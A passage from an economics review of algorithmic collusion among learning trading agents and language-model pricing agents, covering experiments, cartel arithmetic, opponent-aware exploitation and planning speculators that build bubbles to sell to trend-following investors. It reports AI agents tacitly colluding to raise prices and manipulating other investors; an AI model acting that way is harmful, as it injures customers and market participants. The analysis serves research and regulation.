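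Learners this similar may more easily end up cautious together. Suppose one trader in the simplified trading game stops exploring early and settles on the cartel order of 1/4. A rival that is still exploring now faces a fixed opponent, so it can discover that its best reply is 3/8, which earns 0.141 instead of the 0.125 a cartel member earns. If both stop exploring at the same time, neither can discover this reply. At high noise, the same burst of noise trading can also discourage both from placing aggressive orders.

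A mistake is more likely to last when both traders make it. If only one trader is cautious, it earns less than it would under competition, so its estimate for the cautious order falls and it may return to a larger one. Dou and colleagues attach this condition in the July 2024 draft, where they say traders can collude without price triggers "provided they use equally naive algorithms".

### Unequal forgetting rates

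As one check, Dou and colleagues gave the traders different forgetting rates. Their experiment in which traders chose their own rates suggests that the trader with the lower rate would benefit.

The difference is narrow, because the traders still share an algorithm, a menu of orders, a discount factor and the same news. At a learning rate of 0.01, about 63% of the weight in a trader's estimate for an order in a given situation comes from the last 100 times it placed that order there. At 0.02, about the same weight comes from the last 50 times.

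When traders differ, the average collusion index can also mislead. In the example with orders of 1/4 and 3/8, the average is 0.44, which looks like moderate collusion. But the aggressive trader scores 2.13 and the cautious one −1.25, so the cautious trader is doing worse than it would under competition.

### Patience, information and capital

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers who differ in patience or in what they can observe. Each seller's sales fall with its own price and rise with its rival's. In every round, each charges either an agreed high price or the competitive price, and if either cheats, both compete forever after. Let *D* be the profit from cheating for one round, *C* the profit from colluding and *N* the profit from competing. Collusion lasts only if both sellers have a discount factor of at least

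(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

One impatient seller can therefore end collusion, however patient the other is. In the simplified trading game, where traders choose between the cartel order and the competitive one, the threshold discount factor is 0.5. (It is 0.53, the earlier figure, if a cheating trader can choose its best order.) Traders need less patience to collude on orders closer to the competitive one. If each trader orders *e* less than the competitive 1/3, the threshold is 6*e*, so a trader with a discount factor of 0.25 could take part in collusion halfway to the cartel order. A trader that cares only about the current period could not take part in any collusion.

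To study unequal information, Keppo and colleagues assume that a seller notices its rival's cheating with probability *q*. The discount factor required for collusion is then (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *q*(*C* − *N*)), which is 1/(1 + *q*) for a cartel in the trading game. This is 0.67 if the rival notices half of all cheating and 0.91 if it notices a tenth. The better-informed seller has more to gain from cheating, because its rival is less likely to notice. The model has no false alarms, so it understates the discount factor that a noisy market would require.

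Informed traders in the simulated market all see the same price and learn the asset's value once it expires, so none of them is better able to detect cheating than the others. But they could differ in how well they predict the value beforehand. A trader with poor predictions would often order too much or too little, and its rivals could not distinguish these errors from noise trading or cheating.

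Differences in capital would also complicate collusion. Suppose one trader can afford to order at most 1/4. Under competition, its larger rival orders 3/8 and earns 0.141, more than the 0.125 it would get from an equal share of a cartel. Both could gain from a cartel only if the large trader ordered between 0.281 and 0.3125 and the small one ordered the rest of the cartel's total of 1/2. They would therefore have to settle on an unequal split, whereas identical traders can reach a cartel by making the same choice.

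### Pairs of language models

Keppo and colleagues tested their predictions on language models that set prices in a simulated product market. Most experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Each round, the prompt gave each model its costs, discount factor, previous plan and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. The researchers set the models' patience by making the discount factor either 0.95 or 0.

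Each pairing ran ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended and counted as converged once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the cartel price about $1.92. The last column below gives the collusion index, calculated from the average prices with the experiment's demand formula, assuming that both sellers charged the average.

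| Pair of sellers | Rounds to convergence | Average price | Above competitive price | Approximate collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 195.1 | $1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Both patient, one with 14 billion parameters | 458.4 | $1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| One patient, one impatient | 140.8 | $1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 151.2 | $1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
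| Both impatient | 159.0 | $1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |

Convergence alone is not evidence of collusion, since two impatient models converged faster than two patient ones but at the competitive price.

Differences between the sellers reduced collusion, but by less than the theory predicts. In theory, there should be no collusion if one seller is fully impatient or can never detect cheating. Yet the mixed pairs kept about half of the cartel's gain in the first case and about a third in the second. Either something other than the threat of punishment held those prices up, or the AI models did not behave as their prompts described.

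The less cooperative seller, which charged the lower price, earned more. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient model charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60, which would give the impatient model about 13% more profit. In the run with unequal data, the better-informed model settled at $1.55 and its rival at $1.60, which would give the better-informed model about 12% more.

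Models of different sizes took longer to settle on prices, but those prices were barely lower. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that kept its price steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually came to follow it. The larger model then moved to about $1.75, just below its rival's $1.80.

### A language model against a Q-learner

The pairing most relevant to the trading debate was a language model against a Q-learner. No pair converged within 1,000 rounds, either in the ten runs where the Q-learner had stopped updating its table or in the ten where it kept updating. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing algorithms disrupts collusion entirely, because the Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's steady prices as a signal to cooperate.

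Their price figures support a weaker conclusion. The pairs ended 2% above the competitive price when the Q-learner's table was frozen and 8% above it when it was not. These figures use only the lower of the two final prices, so the average of the two was at least as high. The pairs with the unfrozen table therefore ended about as far above the competitive price as the pair with unequal data, which counted as converged.

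The convergence test is also hard for a Q-learner to pass, because a single exploratory price can break a run of 100 similar rounds. If the adaptive Q-learner's exploration schedule restarted when it was paired with the language model, about a quarter of its prices would have been random.

The training also differed from that in the trading simulations. Keppo and colleagues first trained the Q-learner against another Q-learner until its choices had not changed for 100,000 rounds, then paired it with the language model for at most 1,000 rounds. The language model's prices could easily have put the Q-learner in situations it had rarely encountered in training. The experiment shows what can happen when different programs are paired after training, but two programs that learned together for millions of rounds might adapt to each other.

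### More sellers, and a different model

Groups of three, four and five patient models averaged $2.00, $1.63 and $1.51, and the group of five never converged. Keppo and colleagues compare all these prices with the competitive price for two sellers, which makes the larger groups look more competitive than they were. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The groups' prices were therefore 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive price, not the reported 36%, 11% and 3%. The group of three charged exactly what a cartel of three would charge, although the models might have chosen $2.00 because it is a round number.

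Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests five times each with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. Two patient copies charged $2.31 on average. The price fell to $2.00 when one copy was impatient and to $2.09 when one lacked data on its rival. The researchers take this as confirmation that differences weaken collusion.

But $2.31 is well above the cartel price, so the two patient models were driving away customers. If both sellers charged the average price, the index would be about 0.14 for the patient pair, 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience and 0.83 for the pair with unequal data. With this model, differences between the sellers lowered prices but brought profits closer to those of a perfect cartel.

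An instruction to avoid collusion had a larger effect than any difference between sellers. It lowered the price set by two patient copies of GPT-5-mini to $1.04, barely above their cost of $1.00. Q-learners can't be given such an instruction because they have no prompt.

### Markets that mix providers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used the same demand formula for markets with four sellers, each run by a cheap language model with its reasoning set to the minimum. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each model received all four sellers' prices from the last 20 rounds. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. A run counted as settled if at most five of those 50 rounds included a price change.

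With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the cartel price 2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Average collusion index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
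| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Average prices stayed above the competitive level in every mixed market, though only by about 6% when all four models were different. Mixing did not reliably reduce profits. The average index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

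Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest starting price, and its markets tended to settle at higher prices. DeepSeek sellers scored 0.24 among themselves but 0.87 when sharing a market with two Gemini sellers. GPT's prices kept drifting, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop most markets from settling.

Evidence for an effect of any particular mix is weaker. In Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from its uniform counterparts after correction for multiple comparisons. The market with one trader of each kind narrowly passed a second test. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs collected a day apart.

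The model that kept prices high did not earn most of the profit. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same ranking in the market with one of each model, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in that market, at 0.16 to 0.12.

Gemini kept losing because it rarely responded to its losses. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude did so after 18%. Their high prices therefore came more from inertia than from punishment, so this result is closer to the high-noise result in the trading game than to the price-trigger result.

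### From prices to orders

Both studies concern pricing, where a cautious competitor has a different effect than in a trading market. When a seller charges more, its rivals' most profitable price rises too, so one model with a high price can lead even a selfish rival to charge more. If three sellers charge the cartel price of 2.05, the fourth would maximise its profit for the round by charging about 1.60, well above the competitive price of 1.33.

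In the trading game, caution has the opposite effect on rivals. When one trader reduces its order from 1/3 to 1/4, the other's best reply rises from 1/3 to 3/8, which cancels half of the reduction. A cautious trader is also harder to follow, because rivals cannot see its order. Lee's result that a single model can lift a whole market may therefore not apply to this game.

The finding about who gains should carry over more directly. All informed traders pay the same price, so their profits are proportional to their orders, and the trader who limits its orders most earns the least.

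An erratic trader could also disrupt price triggers, much as GPT kept product markets from settling. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, learners stopped punishing when noise reached somewhere between 2% and 15% of a competitive order. A third trader whose orders varied that much for no apparent reason would add a similar amount of noise, which might also encourage over-pruning.

Lee also summarises an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors that is closer to trading because the sellers chose quantities. Pairs of the same language model colluded about as much as pairs of models from different providers. However, the sellers had two products and could collude by each withdrawing from a different one. Informed traders in a single asset do not have that option, although trading firms could similarly divide up assets.

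### Learners among traders with fixed rules

In the baseline simulated market, the informed traders all learn, while the information-insensitive investors and the market maker follow rules. The baseline therefore does not show what happens when an informed trader follows a rule.

The simplified game shows that the rule matters. Suppose two learners share the market with an informed trader that always places the competitive order for three traders, 1/4. If the learners collude, each reduces its order from 1/4 to 3/16 and earns 12.5% more than under competition, while the trader with the fixed order earns 50% more.

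If the third trader knows how much the learners usually order and always places its best reply, it takes half of the gap left by their total order, *Q*. The learners together then earn *Q*(1 − *Q*)/2, which is highest when *Q* is 1/2. Two learners already order this much when all three traders compete. They cannot gain by ordering less, because the third trader would raise its own order by half of the cut.

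In such a market, three learners could still raise their profits by up to 4%, and five by up to 23%. One rule-based trader can remove the benefit of collusion for two learners, but a market with more learners would need more rule-based traders to do so.

### How different real traders are

Separate trading firms may still use similar programs. Two firms that bought the same trained program from one vendor would come close to the baseline of identical traders. Firms that trained their own programs on the same data, or built them on the same language model, could still make the same mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, similarly describes the high-noise mechanism as "homogenized learning biases among algorithms".

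Copies of a model can behave very similarly. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, although each ran separately and the settings allowed random variation. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. Sharing a base model led these sellers to make the same error, which hurt them as well as their customers.

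Markets can end differently even when all the traders use the same model. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, and the other half settled higher.

Shared data can also make traders wrong at the same moment. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how a public signal about an asset makes every dealer's quotes out of date at once. Some shared errors resemble collusion. If two traders both underrate aggressive orders, both hold back and earn more. But if both wrongly believe that an asset is undervalued, both buy, and each pushes up the price that the other pays. In the simplified game, a trader who buys 1/3 on false news loses 0.11 if only that trader is mistaken, and 0.22 if its rival makes the same mistake.

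Assad and co-authors, as cited by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues, found that profit margins in local German petrol markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that a rival without a learning program can keep a market competitive, but it doesn't show how similar the two programs must be for margins to rise.

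## Rivals that anticipate or exploit the learners

In the main trading simulations, every informed trader learns by the same kind of trial and error. Models of tacit collusion usually fix the algorithm in advance like this, which Dorner gives as a reason to doubt them, since a real firm could switch to a more sophisticated algorithm. An opponent-aware trader is a harder test than an ordinary newcomer or another type of learner, because it looks for ways to exploit the other traders' restraint.

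### The best reply to a trained learner

One way to test whether the collusion can survive a capable rival is to freeze one trader's learned strategy and let the other pick whatever strategy earns it the most. The collusion can survive if the other trader still does best by holding back, but if trading aggressively earns more, the collusion lasts only until a rival discovers this.

As shown earlier for the simplified trading game, if one trader always places the cartel order, the other can raise its own profit from 0.125 to 0.141 by playing its best reply, which cuts the first trader's profit to 0.094. A trader gains less by exploiting a partner that colludes only halfway, as in the baseline simulation.

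| Frozen trader's order | Rival's profit if it places the same order | Rival's best reply | Rival's profit from best reply | Frozen trader's profit then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 (cartel) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| 0.292 (halfway) | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| 0.333 (competition) | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The rival gains 12.5% by exploiting a full cartel member but only about 3% by exploiting a partner that colludes halfway. Its aggressive trading also makes prices more accurate. The price closes 58% of the gap when both traders collude halfway and 65% when one exploits the other, compared with 67% under competition. A single capable rival would therefore undo most of the loss of price accuracy, even if the learner never changed.

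The gain from cheating lasts against an over-pruned trader, because that trader does not react to cheating. A rival that knows the pricing rule and sees the asset's value after each round can also find the gain without trial and error. It can estimate its partner's order from the price, with some error from noise. Even at the high noise setting, about 160 rounds with average news would be enough to tell a partner that colludes halfway from one that competes. By comparison, the Q-learners' exploration rate takes about 14 million periods to halve.

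According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning firms can lock in high prices forever, and tests for punishment can miss such prices. A best-reply test would detect a high price that doesn't respond to rivals, because a rival could profit by undercutting it.

Price-trigger learners limit how much a rival can gain by cheating. Under the strategy that Dou and colleagues fitted to their low-noise results, cheating triggers competition about a third of the time. A rival that played its best reply in every period would spend about 30% of its time being punished. Its average profit would be 0.1211, slightly less than the 0.1215 it would earn by colluding.

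A rival might still profit slightly by raising its order too little for the trained learners to punish. In the earlier tests, the learners ignored a burst of noise equal to 0.25% of an average order but reacted to one of 2.5%. Even if a rival could raise its order by 2.5% without setting off punishment, it would earn only about 0.7% more, so knowing the exact trigger would help it very little.

A capable rival could also try a completely different strategy. A computer could calculate the rival's best reply to a frozen table exactly, because the table has only 3,100 situations and the rival has 15 possible orders in each. That calculation would show whether the learned punishment deters every kind of cheating or only the kinds the experimenters tried.

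The gain is larger in Lillo and Macrì's selling game under the same test. If one program is certain to sell evenly, the other minimizes its cost by selling about 24 shares in the first step and fewer in each later step, finishing in eight steps. Its cost falls from $11.00 to $9.68, while the even seller's rises to $13.40, more than the roughly $12.07 each would pay under competition. The even seller could not retaliate in the next sale.

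### Anticipating how a rival learns

An over-pruned trader that keeps updating its table may eventually stop trading cautiously. Suppose it ignores future profits and rates caution at 0.125, while its rating for aggression is stuck at 0.111. Once a rival exploits it, caution earns 0.094. At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.01, its rating for caution drops below 0.111 after 59 cautious orders in the same situation, and the trader turns aggressive. With 3,100 equally common situations, this would take about 180,000 periods.

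A rival that anticipated this could order just under 0.306 instead of 0.375. Its partner would then earn slightly more than 0.111 and remain cautious, and the rival could earn 0.136 indefinitely. This is better than earning 0.141 while it lasts only if the rival is patient, with a discount factor above about 0.97 from one order in that situation to the next.

Opponent-aware learning applies this idea more generally. An ordinary learner treats its rivals as part of the environment, but an opponent-aware learner estimates how its actions will change what its rivals learn, and accounts for the later effect on its profits when choosing an action.

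Whether this leads to exploitation or cooperation depends on how the rival responds. Suppose a trader expects its rival to order *b* more units for every extra unit it orders itself. An extra unit then closes a further 1 + *b* of the gap, which costs the trader (1 + *b*)*x* on the *x* units it already orders. When both traders order *x*, the extra unit itself earns 1 − 2*x*. Each trader stops adding units when the two are equal:

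*x* = 1 / (3 + *b*)

| What each trader expects if it orders one more unit | *b* | Order of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival also orders one more | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| The rival does not respond | 0 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| The rival orders half a unit less | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The first row shows the cartel outcome and the second shows competition. In the third, each trader tries to push the other back, and both end up worse off than under competition.

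If one trader is opponent-aware and the other only learns its best reply, the aware trader can exploit the learner by ordering 1/2 every time. The learner eventually settles on 1/4. The aware trader then earns 0.125 and the learner 0.063, while the price closes three-quarters of the gap, more than under competition. This strategy is impossible in Dou and colleagues' two-trader experiment, where the largest order available is 0.342.

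An opponent-aware trader could also teach its rival to cooperate by copying the rival's order from the previous period. The rival would earn 0.111 if it repeatedly ordered 1/3, and 0.125 if it repeatedly ordered 1/4. A learner that cared about future profits could discover that the smaller order earns more, which would bring both traders to the cartel outcome.

When noise is high, exploiting a rival is easier than cooperating with it. To cooperate by copying a rival, a trader must infer the rival's latest order from the price, which is easy at low noise and nearly impossible at high noise. To exploit an over-pruned rival, it needs to know only the rival's average order. An opponent-aware trader could therefore sustain collusion when noise is low and break it up when noise is high.

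Neither Dou and colleagues nor Lillo and Macrì report tests against a rival that models how the others learn. Keppo and colleagues came closer by pairing a language model with a Q-learner, but they did so in a product market.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Roth and co-authors found in *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats* that a capable seller can keep prices high without either seller threatening the other. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) summarizes their result as follows: if one firm uses any no-regret learning algorithm and the other maximizes its own revenue, prices approach the monopoly level. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought the idea to a wider audience.

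Over time, a no-regret algorithm does at least about as well on average as if it had kept the best single price throughout. A rival can choose its own prices so that the learner's best price is a high one, which means the no-regret property does not guarantee competition.

Suppose each customer will pay up to $10, two sellers have no costs, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. One seller charges $10 half the time and $4.80 the other half, at random. The other is a learning algorithm. It can charge $9.99 and win half the sales, for an average of about $5 per customer, or charge $4.79 and win them all, for $4.79 per customer. It learns to charge $9.99. The first seller then makes the sale whenever it charges $4.80, for an average of $2.40 per customer. If it always charged $10, it would lose every sale to a rival charging $9.99. Customers pay about $7.40 on average, although competition would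 push the price close to zero.

Neither seller reacts to the other's last price, so neither is punishing the other. The first seller could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than $9.99, but the learner would then cut its own price. The high prices depend on the first seller giving up this short-term gain.

*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) denies that this is algorithmic collusion, because one player draws its prices from a fixed distribution and the other learns to respond to it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) attributes a related view to Hartline, who describes some high prices as one firm's failure to compete. It also mentions a proposal to certify individually that each algorithm competes. The learner in the example might pass such a test, since it charges its best price, but the seller with the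 fixed distribution would not.

The sellers' example does not carry over to informed traders, who order more when a rival orders less. A trader therefore exploits a learner by ordering more, as in the example where the aware trader ordered 1/2 and the price ended up more accurate than under competition. Random orders would not change this, because in the simplified game the learner's best reply depends only on the average order it faces. Dealers, however, compete by quoting prices, so they could use the sellers' strategy.

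Programs that estimate a model of the market can also arrive at high prices without threats. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each firm estimates a demand curve from its own past prices and sales, ignores its competitors, and charges the price that looks most profitable. The paper proves that firms end up charging more than the competitive price if the prices they try early on fall within a certain range of similar prices.

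The formula for *b* suggests how a similar error could affect traders. A trader that ignores its rival attributes the whole price movement to its own orders. If the rival tends to order more when it does, the trader overestimates its price impact and orders too little. If their orders always rise by the same amount, each settles on the cartel order. But if one usually orders less when the other orders more, both underestimate their price impact and trade more aggressively than competitors would. A shared model or burst of news could push their orders in the same direction, but best replies push them in opposite directions.

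High prices can also come and go. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that use standard statistical methods and care only about current profit. Their prices become competitive in the long run, but before that they repeatedly rise to collusive levels and then fall. The paper suggests that such periods may be common when there are complementarities, meaning that one firm's higher price makes a higher price more attractive to the other. Informed traders in the simplified game face the opposite incentive, so this result too probably applies better to dealers.

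### Whether more capable programs compete

*Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion?*, a review published by PYMNTS in 2026, concludes that high prices often come from limitations in the algorithms' design, and that more sophisticated algorithms often learn to compete. One of the strongest studies supporting this view is *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin and co-authors. As Lillo and Macrì summarize it, simple Q-learners cooperate because they explore poorly, as described earlier, and because their learning rate declines too fast, while more sophisticated algorithms do not collude. On this view, regulators should worry about high prices only when the algorithms are unsophisticated.

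This is persuasive for over-pruning, which better exploration or a lower forgetting rate can correct. It is less persuasive for price triggers, because a trader that fully understood the threat of punishment would still have a reason to restrain its trading. In experiments by Asker and co-authors, the programs with memory also kept prices above the competitive level, even though they learned from extra information.

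There is also evidence of collusion among more advanced learners. Cont and Xiong simulated competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the Q-learner's table. The market makers learned to keep their spreads strictly above the competitive level, which Lillo and Macrì describe as tacit collusion. Lillo and Macrì cite another study that found tacit collusion among such market makers, and their own neural networks also ended up close to the cartel schedule.

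These results are compatible with the review because "sophisticated" can mean different things. A neural network can handle many more situations than a table, but it may still explore poorly and have no model of its rivals. Cont and Xiong's result shows that replacing the table with a neural network is not enough to restore competition, but it leaves open whether their market makers would keep their wide spreads against a rival that deliberately searched for the best reply.

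Advanced learners also make mistakes. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained neural-network investors in a market calibrated to have realistic return predictability. They tested whether the investors could learn to use public signals, infer other investors' demand from prices and allow for their own price impact. The investors behaved broadly like a trader who already knew how the market worked, but in some conditions they fell short quantitatively. A real rival trained this way might therefore find only part of the gain from exploiting a cautious learner.

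Human traders could be capable rivals too. Goldstein reports that theoretical work still in progress suggests humans may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases. The work assumes that humans may have sources of information that the programs lack, while the programs are better at learning from prices.

The type of rival also affects whether the simulations apply to real markets. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that experiments on AI agents are quite credible because the agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory or a real market. That removes a common problem with experiments on people. But even if an over-pruned trader behaves identically in both places, it could earn a collusive profit against a copy of itself in the laboratory and less than the competitive profit against a capable trader in a real market.

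### Traders that plan ahead

Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested more capable traders in their follow-up study. Goldstein calls the original Q-learners reactive because they adjust their ratings only after seeing what an order earned. The new traders use "coupled Q-learning", which adds a planning module that helps them anticipate how the market will develop and act accordingly.

Planning ahead adds little in the original trading game if rivals do not respond, because each asset lasts one period and today's order does not otherwise affect tomorrow's profit. The follow-up study therefore uses a different market, in which prices follow a path over time and other investors react to that path.

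Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market with a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct mispricing, and positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When the speculators buy together on good news, positive-feedback investors follow and push the price above the asset's value, and the speculators then sell to them. The speculators can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and buying back. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) likewise identifies positive-feedback investors as the ones AI speculators could manipulate.

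Dou points out two reasons why this is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. First, once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others. Suppose two speculators each hold one unit, the price is $10 above value, and each sale lowers it by $2. If they sell together, each gets $6 above value. If one sells first, it gets $8 above value, and the falling price may prompt the positive-feedback investors to sell too, which would leave the other speculator with less than $6. Speculators that anticipate this may be unwilling to build the bubble.

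The other difficulty is that if one speculator fails to join in and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. In the simulations, the speculators still learned to coordinate without communicating, by following what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein says these resemble the earlier price-trigger strategies but require more because the behavior is more complex.

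These results are evidence against the claim that coordination requires simple learners. They do not show that planners would reproduce the original form of collusion, because the study changed both the learning method and the market. Training reactive and planning traders in the same markets, with and without positive-feedback investors, would separate the two effects. The published summaries also do not give the size of the gain, so the planners' profits cannot be compared with the original index of 0.75.

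A bubble alone is also weak evidence of collusion. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites De Long and co-authors, who showed that rational speculators may amplify the trades of positive-feedback investors. It derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a fixed formula. The evidence for coordination in the planning study is therefore that its speculators depart from the non-collusive benchmark, as Goldstein reports, and that they follow trigger rules. Dou reports that the speculators converge on destabilizing strategies when feedback trading is strong, so the result also depends on there being enough trend-following investors to exploit.

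Planners might also exploit reactive learners. If a Q-learner buys a long-lasting asset and the price rises, its rating for buying goes up and it may buy again. It then trades much like a positive-feedback investor, and a planner that recognized the pattern could push up the price and sell to it. An experiment with both in one market would show whether planners share their profits with reactive learners or take profits from them.

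## Learning time and whether trading firms would use such learners

Dou and colleagues' Q-learners took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to converge, including the final million in which no trader's strategy changed. A simulation needs only computing power to run that many periods, but a firm whose program learned by trading real money would need a market that stayed much the same throughout.

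### From periods to years

An exchange that opens for 6.5 hours a day, 252 days a year, offers about 5.9 million seconds of trading a year.

| One period every | 20 million periods | 50 billion periods | The final million periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17 years | 42,000 years | 10 months |
| Second | 3.4 years | 8,500 years | 2 months |
| Millisecond | Just under a trading day | 8.5 years | 17 minutes |

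The first row is realistic for some markets. In the trading game, all orders in a period trade at one price, and the Taiwan Stock Exchange worked similarly until 2020. According to Aldridge, its auctions were 25 seconds apart in 2010 and 5 seconds apart by 2014.

The last row is harder to match with a real market, because at the end of each period of the trading game, the trader learns what the asset was worth. A high-frequency firm could use the price a moment later as a stand-in for that value. But if the asset were an option, with one expiring each trading day, 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years.

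A firm could learn faster by pooling its experience across stocks. If it traded 1,000 stocks once a second and treated them all as the same asset, it would collect 20 million periods in less than a day. It could learn to collude this way only if the stocks behaved alike and the same rival traded all of them.

The lower figure of 20 million probably comes from settings in which exploration fades quickly. On the baseline schedule, more than a third of a trader's orders would still be random at that point. The exploration rate takes about 92 million periods to fall to 1%. That is 16 years of trading if each period lasts a second, or four trading days if each lasts a millisecond.

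Other kinds of simulated learners have been slow too, including the dealers in the study by Cartea and co-authors.

### What the firm would earn while it waited

The headline index of 0.75 describes traders that have finished learning. Dou and colleagues' account of how price triggers develop implies that profits fall at first. The index starts at about 0.68, while orders are random, falls toward 0 as both traders turn aggressive, and recovers only once they learn that trading cautiously is more profitable. In the units of the two-trader example, profit per period falls from about 0.121 to 0.111 and then recovers to about 0.122. A firm that judged the program by its recent results might switch it off during the decline, before any collusion had developed.

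With a wider menu of orders, the early losses would be much larger. Suppose a trader picks at random from orders between 0 and 2/3, which is twice the competitive order, while its rival places the competitive order. The trader earns 0.074 per period on average, a third less than the 0.111 it would earn by also placing the competitive order.

On the baseline schedule, each trader places about 20 million random orders. If each order costs this much, the extra profit from halfway collusion would take another 71 million periods to repay the loss. That is 12 years at one period per second, or three trading days at one per millisecond. The cost of learning is therefore a strong reason for slow traders not to use such learners, but a much weaker one for the fastest traders.

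A firm could avoid most of the loss by using a narrow menu of orders, as Dou and colleagues did. They could calculate the right range because they wrote the market's rules, but a firm would have to guess it, perhaps from the orders its human traders usually place.

### Why a changing market makes learning harder

A Q-learner's estimates describe the market as it was when the trader collected the experience. At the baseline forgetting rate, each estimate depends mostly on the last 100 times the trader tried a given order in a given situation. While the trader is choosing orders at random, those tries span about 4.65 million periods if all situations are equally common. At one period a second, this is about 200 trading days.

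The problem gets worse as exploration fades. Once only 1% of orders are random, the trader retries an abandoned order about once every 4.65 million periods. At one period a second, the last 100 tries span 79 years. If a change in the market made that order profitable again, the trader would be very slow to learn this.

Even a small change in price impact can greatly alter the degree of collusion, because the competitive and cartel orders are close together. Suppose two traders stop learning when their orders are halfway between the competitive and cartel levels, which gives a collusion index of 0.75. If price impact then rises by 10%, the competitive and cartel orders both shrink. The traders' unchanged orders are now only 15% of the way from competition to the cartel, and their index falls to 0.28. If price impact falls by 10%, their index rises to 0.98. Price impact is unlikely to stay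 within 10% of its starting level for years, so the degree of collusion could swing widely even without further learning.

Rivals also change. Both traders in the simulation learn at the same time, but the design of their programs stays fixed. A real firm would replace its program from time to time, leaving its competitors' programs trained against a trader that no longer exists.

### The case against deployment

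Critics who doubt that any trading firm would use such a learner have three reasons:

- Random orders lose money.
- A trading desk has limits on the size and risk of its positions, and a program that starts by ordering at random could not respect them without a heavily restricted menu.
- Firms test strategies before using them and withdraw those that lose, so a learner that needs millions of periods of poor results would not survive.

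Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) make part of this argument in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They point out that random learning in a live market can be expensive, that firms know little about their competitors, and that in practice firms train pricing programs offline first. Yang raises the same concern about trading, with doubts about long offline training and a stable market.

Supervisors have given firms another reason for caution. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, said that Hall called for rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. A head of trading with that responsibility has little reason to approve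 millions of random orders.

But rules that remove losing strategies might not remove collusion. Two traders that both trade cautiously earn more than two that compete, so a firm that checked only whether its program made money would keep it. To detect over-pruning, the firm would have to check whether a different order would have earned more.

Comparing the profits from different orders takes little computation in a simulator. At the high noise setting, a trader whose partner colludes halfway could earn about 3% more by ordering more aggressively. Noise moves its profit by much more than that, so the trader would need about 2,500 trials of each order on typical news to detect the difference reliably. If the simulator replayed the same noise for both orders, about 40 trials would be enough. A test for losses could therefore miss over-pruning that a proper comparison of orders would detect.

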